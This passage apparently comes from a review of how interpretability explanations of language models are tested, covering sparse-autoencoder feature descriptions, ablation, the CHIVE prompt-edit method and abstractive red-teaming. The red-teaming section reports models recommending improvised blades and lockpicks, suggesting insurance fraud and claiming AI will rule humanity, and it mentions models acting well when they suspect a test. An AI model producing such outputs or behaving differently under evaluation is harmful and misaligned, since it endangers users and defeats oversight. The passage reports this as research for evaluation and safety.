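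They tested each description by comparing the neuron's activations on texts written to fit it with its activations on ordinary texts. In GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85. Descriptions taken at random from other neurons scored 0.65 by the same method, which is above the chance level of 0.5 partly because choosing the best of five favors lucky results. Averaged over all five, the real descriptions scored 0.65 and the random ones 0.52. So the best description was usually informative, but many of the others were weak.

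Using five groups for every unit can also split a single concept. A unit that fires on all pets might get separate descriptions for dogs, cats, hamsters, rabbits and parrots. The descriptions would be fairly similar, so the unit would not look very polysemantic, but no step in the method would combine them into "pets".

The size of an autoencoder also affects how broad its features are. Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco feature in an autoencoder with one million features corresponded to two features in one with four million, and to 11 in one with 34 million. This is called feature splitting. "San Francisco" might be the right description of the original feature but too broad for each of the 11, so a description written for one autoencoder may not fit the corresponding features in another.

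Feature absorption is harder to notice because a broad feature remains but develops exceptions. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for pets and another for the details that distinguish dogs. A text about a dog should activate both. But training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, and it can use one fewer for dog texts by storing the information about pets in the dog feature as well. The pet feature then doesn't activate on texts about dogs. If half of all texts about pets are about dogs, the average number of active features per pet text falls from 1.5 to 1, and the reconstruction is just as accurate.

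In 2024 Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues reported a feature for words beginning with S that didn't fire on "short", because a separate feature for that word fired instead. Close negatives would show that "words beginning with S" is too broad a description of this feature. But the explainer has found the natural concept, and the exception comes from how the autoencoder divides information among its features. Adding "except 'short'" would make the description more accurate, but it could wrongly suggest that the language model itself treats "short" as an exception.

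Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are designed to prevent this. They contain nested dictionaries, and training requires each one to reconstruct the activations without the features that come after it:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum runs over several values of m. Suppose the pet feature is in the smallest dictionary and the dog feature only in a larger one, and that "pet" and "dog details" each contribute one unit of squared length to x. On a dog text, the smallest dictionary's error is 1 if the pet feature fires and 2 if it doesn't. The full dictionary has no error either way, so the smallest dictionary's error term is what trains the pet feature to keep firing on dogs. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption with this method, but slightly less accurate reconstructions. We still have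 to choose between "dog" and "pet", but the method makes it more likely that each will have its own feature.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the general problem as a mismatch between the number of features and the number of concepts. With too few features, some concepts are missing or share a feature. With too many, some features are unused or duplicate each other. They say we have to choose a level of detail before judging whether there are too few or too many features, so we can't simply read the number of concepts off the model.

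They also object to averages that count every feature equally. Across the autoencoders they tested, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on each input. The features that contributed most were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so a good average score can hide poor descriptions of them.

Some of the most influential features may not reappear when researchers train the autoencoder again. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in a second autoencoder that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause was a single direction that accounted for nearly all the variation in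 the model's activations. An autoencoder can build this direction from many combinations of features, and each training run used a different combination.

A description of such a feature could be accurate for one autoencoder but reveal little about the language model. Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The features responsible made up only about 1% of each autoencoder, and the share of all features that reappeared stayed between 44% and 68%.

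## Interventions that separate causes from correlates

The label "pets" could mean that text about pets makes a unit fire, or that the unit makes the model write about pets. Either claim can be true without the other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when its activation is raised. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

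*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder's encoder weights determine when a feature fires, while its decoder weights determine what the feature adds to the model's activations. Testing a claim about when a feature fires takes a different intervention from testing a claim about what it adds.

| Intervention | What researchers change | What they can learn |
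|---|---|---|
| editing the text | words in the input | what makes the unit fire |
| ablation | the unit's activation, usually to zero | whether the output depends on the unit |
| steering | the unit's activation, to a high value | what the unit can make the model write |
| swapping | the unit's activation, to its value on another text | whether the unit carries a particular piece of information |

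Observation can't replace these interventions, however strong the correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example with two activations that are always equal, where the output depends only on the second. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. More generally, they prove that if an edit moves the activations in a direction along which they never vary across the observed texts, those observations can't determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about the network.

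### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by both observation and intervention. For the observational test, they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6%. Even for these descriptions, on average, about a third of the texts that a description covered did not activate the neuron (precision 0.64), and the description left out half of the texts that did (recall 0.50), for an F1 score of 0.56. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday", and it also fired on a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

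The interventions tested whether the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions by swapping activations between inputs, as in causal abstraction. For example, if a neuron carries the year, recording its activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserting it while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together accounted for about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers and naming capital cities. In each task they swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose descriptions scored highest for the concept.

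Swapping neurons chosen by their descriptions worked about as well as swapping neurons chosen at random, except for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. Some neurons therefore did carry the information, but the descriptions mostly identified the wrong ones.

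Even that 20% amounts to hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence against any one description, since other neurons may carry the same information. The task may also be the wrong one for that neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that an early neuron might detect numbers and a later one compare them, though "numerical values" would describe both.

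### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, and several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" that fire on such text. They usually compare activations on reasoning text with activations on other text. But reasoning text also contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so this comparison would also pick out a feature that responds only to those words.

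Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to tell the two apart. They took reasoning text from worked math problems and from answers to general questions, and ordinary text from a large web collection. For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in every 64-token piece and calculated Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

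The candidates were the 100 features with the highest d in each of 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they distinguished the two kinds of text.

Next, they found the words that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They put three words at the start, scattered them through the text, or used them to replace random words. They also tried short sequences of words, and single words together with the context that usually precedes them. If a feature responds to reasoning, adding "wait" to a text that contains no reasoning should have little effect on its activation.

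Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became more active, depending on the configuration. That range includes effects as small as d = 0.2, and each feature was classified by its most effective insertion. Counting only large effects (d of at least 0.8), the share was between 23% and 66% in the main configurations. A few words are enough to explain much of the activity of many candidates, but not all.

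Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the remaining candidates with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. The model saw the words and texts that most strongly activated a feature, guessed what the feature responded to, and wrote two kinds of test:

- Texts that fit the guess but contained no reasoning. These counted as counterexamples if they activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
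- Paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning texts, with the same reasoning in different words. These counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of the maximum.

This continued for up to ten rounds per feature, after which Gemini classified the feature based on all the results. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of "We are given" or "The problem asks".

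The counterexamples show that "reasoning" is too broad a label for these features, and the paraphrases show that it is also too narrow. The label fits the original texts because the openings and the reasoning usually occur together.

### Why sparsity may favor a fixed phrase

Ma and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of how this could happen. Suppose the model's activations on a piece of reasoning text are

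h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction for a fixed cue, such as "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The autoencoder chooses feature activations z to minimize

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the activations. If the columns of W are exactly these k perpendicular directions, the best solution shrinks every component of h by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

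Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue is a single component of size 1, which shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The varied part has the same squared length on average, but if it is spread over 100 directions, a typical component is 0.1. Most of these components fall below the cut-off and become zero, leaving about 1% of the squared length. With ten directions, about 32% would remain. Ma and colleagues prove that the remaining amount falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

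Ma and colleagues assume in their model that reasoning has no fixed component of its own. If the network used one direction whenever it checked an earlier step, for example, the autoencoder would keep that direction as easily as it keeps the one for "wait". They present the model as motivation for their experiments. It shows how an autoencoder could keep a correlate of reasoning instead of reasoning itself, but it doesn't show that this must happen.

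### What the negative result leaves open

Ma and colleagues call their definition of a reasoning feature "intentionally strict". The feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, must not fire on typical reasoning phrases alone, and must keep firing when the reasoning is paraphrased. A feature for one kind of reasoning, such as checking a sum, would not fail the last condition just because it ignores other kinds, since the paraphrases start from texts that activate the feature.

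The search for counterexamples is harder to interpret because, like a test with close negatives, it shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Running the same search on features with well-established descriptions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would show how often it finds counterexamples even to good descriptions.

Another difficulty is that the tests depend on whether a text contains reasoning, not whether the model is reasoning as it reads. An inserted "wait" might lead the model to reconsider what came before. A feature for reconsidering would then fire, and the insertion test would mistakenly count it as a response to the word.

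Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could also be spread over many features. Their mathematical model suggests this, since it divides the varied part of the activations into many small components. Testing one feature at a time could not detect such reasoning, just as Huang and colleagues learned little about groups of hundreds of neurons by swapping one.

The main evidence on the other side comes from steering. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of amplifying one or a few features in six models prompted to answer directly. The models began to reason in steps and came close to the accuracy they reach when prompted to do so, with shorter outputs. Suppressing the features made performance worse when the prompt asked for steps.

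Both findings can be right because one is about what activates a feature and the other is about what the feature does. A feature might fire on "Let's break down" and also lead the model to break a problem down. "Reasoning" would then be a poor description of its activation but a fair one of its effect. Ma and colleagues also steered three of their candidate features, in one model, by adding twice each feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a science test, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. An edit that strong may simply have damaged the model, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the features have a role in reasoning.

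### Describing the effect on the output

Most explainers see only texts that activate a unit, so their descriptions can easily miss what it does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of giving the explainer information about the output instead:

- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
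- TokenChange raises the feature's activation while the model reads 32 random prompts. The explainer receives the tokens whose scores change the most.

VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but it assumes that the feature acts directly on the output. TokenChange intervenes on the feature and measures its effects, including those that pass through later layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a description against the model's output by separately amplifying the feature and two random features. A judge then tried to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Like the faithfulness measure in FADE, this tests the feature's effect rather than what activates it. On one group of Gemma 2 features, descriptions based on activating texts succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for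 TokenChange.

The order reversed on the test of what activates the unit. For neurons in a Llama 3.1 model, the usual descriptions succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining the sources of information generally worked best on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combinations scored 6–10% higher than the best single method.

This gain doesn't show that the combined descriptions were at a better level of abstraction. In the input test, a language model wrote five texts to fit the description and five neutral ones, and the description passed if average activation was higher on the first five. Like the score used to train SAEExplainer, this test can reject a description that is completely wrong but may pass one that is too narrow or too broad.

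The two kinds of description often differ in breadth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For another 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the "trade war" example. For the remaining 23, the output-based description was more general. Both descriptions can be correct in such cases, since a feature could fire only on sparrows and still promote words about birds of all kinds. Combining the two in one phrase hides this difference, so it would be clearer to publish them separately, as "fires on" and "promotes".

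Output-based descriptions can also help to find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 features that had no recorded activations, using prompts based on these descriptions and on the tokens behind them. They activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations and 9.1% of those from its intermediate layers. Most of the activated features needed only a start marker and a single token, which shows that they can fire but not what they respond to in ordinary text.

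The more useful kind of description may depend on the layer. Liu and Deng compared each feature's weights with the model's vocabulary, without running any text through the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features matched a coherent group of input tokens but hardly any matched a group of output tokens, while in late layers the reverse was true. They then removed features that matched a group of output tokens and measured the change in the score of the best-matching token. They paired these features with comparable ones that had no such match, and removing the matched feature caused the larger change in 88–100% of pairs.

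### Testing whether the model needs a feature

Ablation can show whether a feature matters for a particular output. The simplest cases are features that fire on a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such features and measured the change in the model's score for the word. The score fell significantly more than when they removed matched control features in 178 of 208 layers, across several models and autoencoders.

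Many of these effects are small, though, so "necessary" may overstate them. Only 13% of the features for ordinary nouns changed the word's score by more than 0.1 when removed, enough to change its odds by about 10%. For numbers and digits, 58% did. In the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, the word kept roughly its original rank after 96–98% of removals, which suggests that other features made up for the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats a weak ablation effect as a sign that the concept may have redundant features. A description that fails this test can therefore still be right about what activates the feature.

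With thousands of features, some will seem necessary by chance. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, addresses this with e-values, which work like winnings from a series of bets that removing the feature has an effect. If it has none, the bets are not expected to make money, so a large total is evidence of an effect. Researchers can stop collecting data whenever they like without making false positives more likely. To keep the expected share of false positives below α among K candidates, the method accepts the k features with the highest e-values if each of them is at least

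K / (αk)

Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 on a task in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. With α at 0.05, a feature passing alone would need an e-value of 1,780, but six can pass together if each reaches about 297. Six passed, and five of them had published interpretations that fit the task. An alternative method, knockoffs, found none. It compares each feature with an artificial copy that has similar correlations but no link of its own to the outcome, so it tests for association, not for the effect of removing the feature.

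Choosing candidates by correlation can also overlook influential features. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but they found the same pattern across four models. A linear prediction from activations got the direction of the effect of removing a feature right only 17–35% of the time. The prediction used only the last token's activations, so it often implied no change for features that fire on earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, were right 91–97% of the time but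 became unreliable for very large edits.

The measured effect of a feature also depends on the token where researchers measure it. They usually choose the token on which the feature fires most strongly, but *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that this token depends heavily on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting point, changing one training choice in each. For any two of them, the strongest token was the same for only about 14% of features. Differences between autoencoders in how much a feature mattered accounted for 7.6% of the variation in measured effects, but for almost none of it once Noël used the same tokens for all six. If a feature fires on all pets but most strongly on dogs, the usual choice of token also shows us only its effect on dogs.

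An ablation test can confirm that a feature affects predictions related to a concept without confirming that the concept describes the feature at the right level of abstraction. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) counts a feature as supported if removing it harms predictions at tokens associated with the concept significantly more than at other tokens. A strong statistical link to the concept only imperfectly predicted which features had this support. Even a supported description can be too broad. Suppose half of all pet tokens are about dogs, and removing a feature raises the prediction error by 0.2 on those tokens and by nothing elsewhere. The average increase over all pet tokens is 0.1, so "pets" can pass the test. Measuring the effect separately on dogs, cats and hamsters would show that the right description is "dogs".

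## Tests of explanations of whole-model behavior

Users and auditors ask about the behavior of the whole model, such as why it refused a request or made a particular mistake. Descriptions of features rarely answer these questions. An explanation of such behavior is a claim about what in the prompt led to it. Researchers can test this claim without looking inside the model, by changing the prompt and checking whether the behavior changes as the explanation implies.

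### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, judged explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, or how well they let a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If the model answers no, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

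In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

To score an explanation, a language model writes related questions, and people decide which answer the explanation implies for each. The test leaves out questions for which it implies no answer. On the remaining questions, there are two measures:

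precision = share of questions on which the model gives the predicted answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions

For example, "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" have three different content words between them and share one, so their similarity by word overlap is 1/3. An explanation tested on only these two questions has a generality of 2/3.

For the pets neuron, precision was the share of covered inputs that set off the target. Chen and colleagues' precision also counts correct predictions of a "no" answer. For example, "Birds can fly and mammals can't" implies that the model will answer no for every mammal.

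Neither precision nor generality can substitute for recall. Suppose the model answers that every bird except penguins can fly. The explanation "Birds of prey can fly" then has perfect precision but is too narrow. Questions about sparrows would show this, but the test leaves them out because the explanation implies nothing about sparrows. Low generality doesn't show that the explanation is too narrow either, because a correct explanation can also apply to only a few similar questions.

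Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, precision averaged about 80%. When they made a model explain the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was, and it was also nearly unrelated to generality.

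People can often guess a model's answer without any explanation, and the 80% includes those guesses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares people's predictions before and after they see the explanation.

### Explanations of longer answers

A reader may be able to predict what a news summary will mention, but not its exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into points, such as "mention the key event" and "include relevant quotes". They gave the model new inputs to which the explanation applied, and measured precision as the average share of points that appeared in the new output.

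The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, based on human judgments. In each pair of figures, one is for explanations written before the answer and the other is for explanations written after it, and which is higher varies.

| Task | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| summarizing news | 0.49–0.52 | 0.81–0.89 |
| giving medical suggestions | 0.20–0.26 | 0.51–0.59 |

In one medical example, the explanation recommended three things for someone with long-lasting nasal symptoms: diagnostic tests, a bacterial culture and a saline nasal wash. For a new patient with the same symptoms, the model's advice included only the nasal wash, so the explanation's precision was 1/3. In automated tests of three other models, precision was also higher for summaries (0.66–0.93) than for medical suggestions (0.46–0.66).

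Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain their behavior better on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. But their prompts asked for high-level explanations of summaries and detailed explanations of medical advice, so the level of abstraction changed along with the task. A high-level explanation such as "Mention the key event" is true of almost any competent news summary, and readers would expect it anyway. GPT-4 Turbo also correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of the news explanations.

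### CHIVE

These tests start from an explanation that the model wrote about itself. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) instead starts from an unexpected behavior and looks for its cause by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
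2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. Investigate. An agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 prompt edits per behavior. After each edit, the target model writes 30 new responses, and another language model answers the same yes-or-no question about each.
4. Verify. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. The evaluation data includes only investigations that score at least 8.

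The judge and the investigator are separate runs of the same model, so they may share some blind spots. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete and treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the steps correctly but gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent renamed the parameters and made other changes to find out why.

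| Parameter names | Other change | Responses with the error |
|---|---|---|
| max, min | none | 87% |
| upper, lower | none | 57% |
| range, offset | none | 20% |
| a, min | none | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | none | 10% |
| max, offset | none | 7% |
| a, b | none | 3% |
| max, min | function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| max, min | comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
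| max, min | request to find bugs | 43% |

Among the names tested, the proportional cause of the errors is roughly a pair of names that suggests an upper and a lower limit. A single name of this kind had little effect. "The names max and min" is too narrow an explanation, because "upper" and "lower" also caused many errors, and "descriptive names" is too broad, because "multiplier" and "offset" caused few.

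The agent also concluded, on weaker evidence, that the error becomes more common the more strongly the names suggest limits. "Range" and "offset" led to six errors in 30 responses, compared with three for "multiplier" and "offset", a difference that could easily be chance. The request to find bugs also halved the error rate, so an explanation that mentions only the names leaves out a condition that matters. All the edits used the same function, so they don't show how often such names mislead Gemma in other code.

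### How finely the edits can distinguish causes

If a behavior occurs half the time both before and after an edit, the measured rates will differ by chance. The standard deviation of the difference is about 13 percentage points with 30 responses per prompt and 22 points with ten. Karvonen and colleagues used ten responses per prompt for their training data, as did *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reused the pipeline on a newer model.

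To test other methods, Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into claims that a given edit would change the rate by at least 30 points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. These limits make the labels reliable but exclude some of the edits that are most informative about the level of abstraction. For example, changing "max" and "min" to "upper" and "lower" reduced the error rate by 30 points, so that edit was left out.

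Three further filters removed claims with a vague mechanism, an effect that didn't reproduce, or an edit that changed several things at once. One example of a vague mechanism is that a model picks a certain name for a character whenever several unrelated elements appear in a story. The filter for vague mechanisms removed between a third and two thirds of the claims, so the remaining claims are skewed toward behaviors whose causes are easy to put into words.

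The reproducibility test is also a small test of abstraction. An agent redid each edit from a description of its purpose, such as changing an athlete to a musician. About 90% of the claims passed, so most of the effects did not depend on the exact wording of the original edit.

### Predicting the effects from activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to find out whether reading a model's activations helps to explain its behavior. A predictor, such as Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

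- an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features with their published descriptions

The table shows how well the predictors ranked true claims above false ones, measured by AUC, for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
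|---|---|---|---|
| conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| with activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| with natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| with sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, without the filters, and with more requests per claim. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

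The predictors did use what they read. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the problem to the tools' descriptions, which nearly always covered the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior but hardly ever the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the link explicitly for only three of 479 true claims. It gave weaker clues for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones, and these clues added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

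Sometimes the tools identified a correlate of the behavior instead of its cause. In one case, a user asked about people's goals on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. But xQc is a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

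The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden behavior and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this training leaves traces of concepts that are out of place in the conversation, which makes them easy to notice. The cause of a natural behavior, by contrast, is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the negative result. Anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need a tool to predict what the edit will do. Tools matter most when no clean edit exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The behaviors in this evaluation were also simpler than many that auditors study, and the predictors could not steer the model or change its activations. Still, they conclude in a blog post about the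 work that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive for now. The quality of the published descriptions could partly explain the sparse autoencoder's negative result, but the other two tools didn't use those descriptions.

### Training models to predict their own behavior

The same data can train a model to predict how edits would change its own answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new investigations, both became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

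The training also helped the models predict whether removing a hint would change their answer, a task it had not included. In one version, users asked for a judgment about a personal conflict and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where there was one and 9% of those where there was not. The larger model improved less, and still identified only 11% of the cases where removing the opinion changed its answer.

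This doesn't show that the models learned to observe their own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on the data about Llama, also predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the predictions in them were confident and specific but often wrong. Vaguer explanations would have implied fewer predictions and so misled the strong models less.

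### Searching for categories of prompts

CHIVE finds an unexpected behavior in a model's responses to existing prompts and then looks for its cause. Red-teaming searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the level of abstraction matters there too. A fixed set of test prompts can miss rare faults, while a prompt optimized to cause a fault may be too peculiar for any user to write. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of prompts that are general enough to include ones real users will write, but specific enough that prompts in the category often cause the fault.

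A category is a list of attributes in plain English, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One language model, trained on public collections of user prompts, proposes categories, and another writes realistic prompts that fit them. The target model answers each prompt, and a third model scores how badly the answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist". The score of a category c is the average over k prompts xᵢ and answers yᵢ:

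R(c) = (1/k) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Rahn and colleagues used 16 prompts per category. For many searches, they added a filter that gave the lowest score to prompts that openly asked for bad behavior.

They tried two ways to find categories with high scores:

- Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories, rewarding it for categories that lead to bad violations. It doesn't train the model that writes the prompts, which helps to keep them realistic.
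- Query-Category Iteration keeps the five worst prompt-and-answer pairs found so far and asks a language model what the prompts have in common. This gives a new category. The method then tries prompts that have only some of its attributes, along with prompts from random categories, and updates the list.

Both methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did in every comparison, with about 100,000 prompts per search. The comparisons covered all 12 principles for Llama 3.1 8B and three principles for three other models. The work covered seven models in total, including those that appeared only in individual examples. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when users asked for lists of prison survival tools, and Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud when users asked for "grey market" car businesses.

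Some of the violations are debatable. Claude Sonnet 4 described childhood memories when asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, which violates a principle against implying that it has a life history. But a user who wanted a personal essay might have expected a fictional narrator.

### How specific a category should be

The category score doesn't measure breadth, so the search can raise the score by adding attributes. Category-Level RL sometimes produced categories with ten or more attributes. Query-Category Iteration limits the number of attributes, and its categories were usually more general but often scored slightly lower.

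For someone deciding which fault to fix first, the expected number of violations may be more useful:

expected violations = number of prompts × share in the category × violation rate

Suppose a model receives ten million prompts. A category that includes one prompt in 10,000 and causes violations 30% of the time would lead to about 300 violations. A category that includes one in a million and causes violations 90% of the time would probably get a higher score but lead to only about nine.

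Rahn and colleagues also tested whether a category could be broader. When users asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in Russian for a certain number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints, 29% of the answers presented migrants as a problem. The researchers then replaced one attribute at a time, such as Russian with Ukrainian or Polish, or Paris with Rome or London. Every replacement lowered the rate, so a category that covered "Slavic languages" or "European cities" would be too broad to keep the rate at 29%. The 29% corresponds to the category's precision, but the category's recall is unknown because the test didn't measure how often such answers occur outside it.

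Attributes can also matter mainly in combination. In a blog post, Rahn and colleagues discuss prompts that ask for a timeline of future technology. These were far more likely to lead to claims that AI will rule over humanity if they were in Chinese and also asked for a sequential list. Neither attribute alone would describe the trigger well.

Replacing one attribute at a time isn't enough to establish such a combination. The next table shows two hypothetical sets of violation rates for prompts about future technology.

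| Prompt | Attributes matter only together | Attributes add up |
|---|---|---|
| English, no list | 2% | 2% |
| Chinese, no list | 2% | 16% |
| English, list | 2% | 16% |
| Chinese, list | 30% | 30% |

In both cases, removing either attribute from the full category lowers the rate. Only a comparison of all four rows shows whether "in Chinese" has an effect without the list.

### Why odd attributes can be the cause

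Rahn and colleagues suspect that the language or layout of a prompt can influence a model's views about AI through an effect that *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found in several models. After its initial training on a large body of text, a model goes through post-training, in which developers teach it to be a useful assistant. They combine many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behavior. If the prompts in one dataset share an incidental feature, the model may learn to produce that dataset's behavior whenever it encounters the feature.

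When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The form of the question apparently led the model to contradict the user, even though it could give the correct sum.

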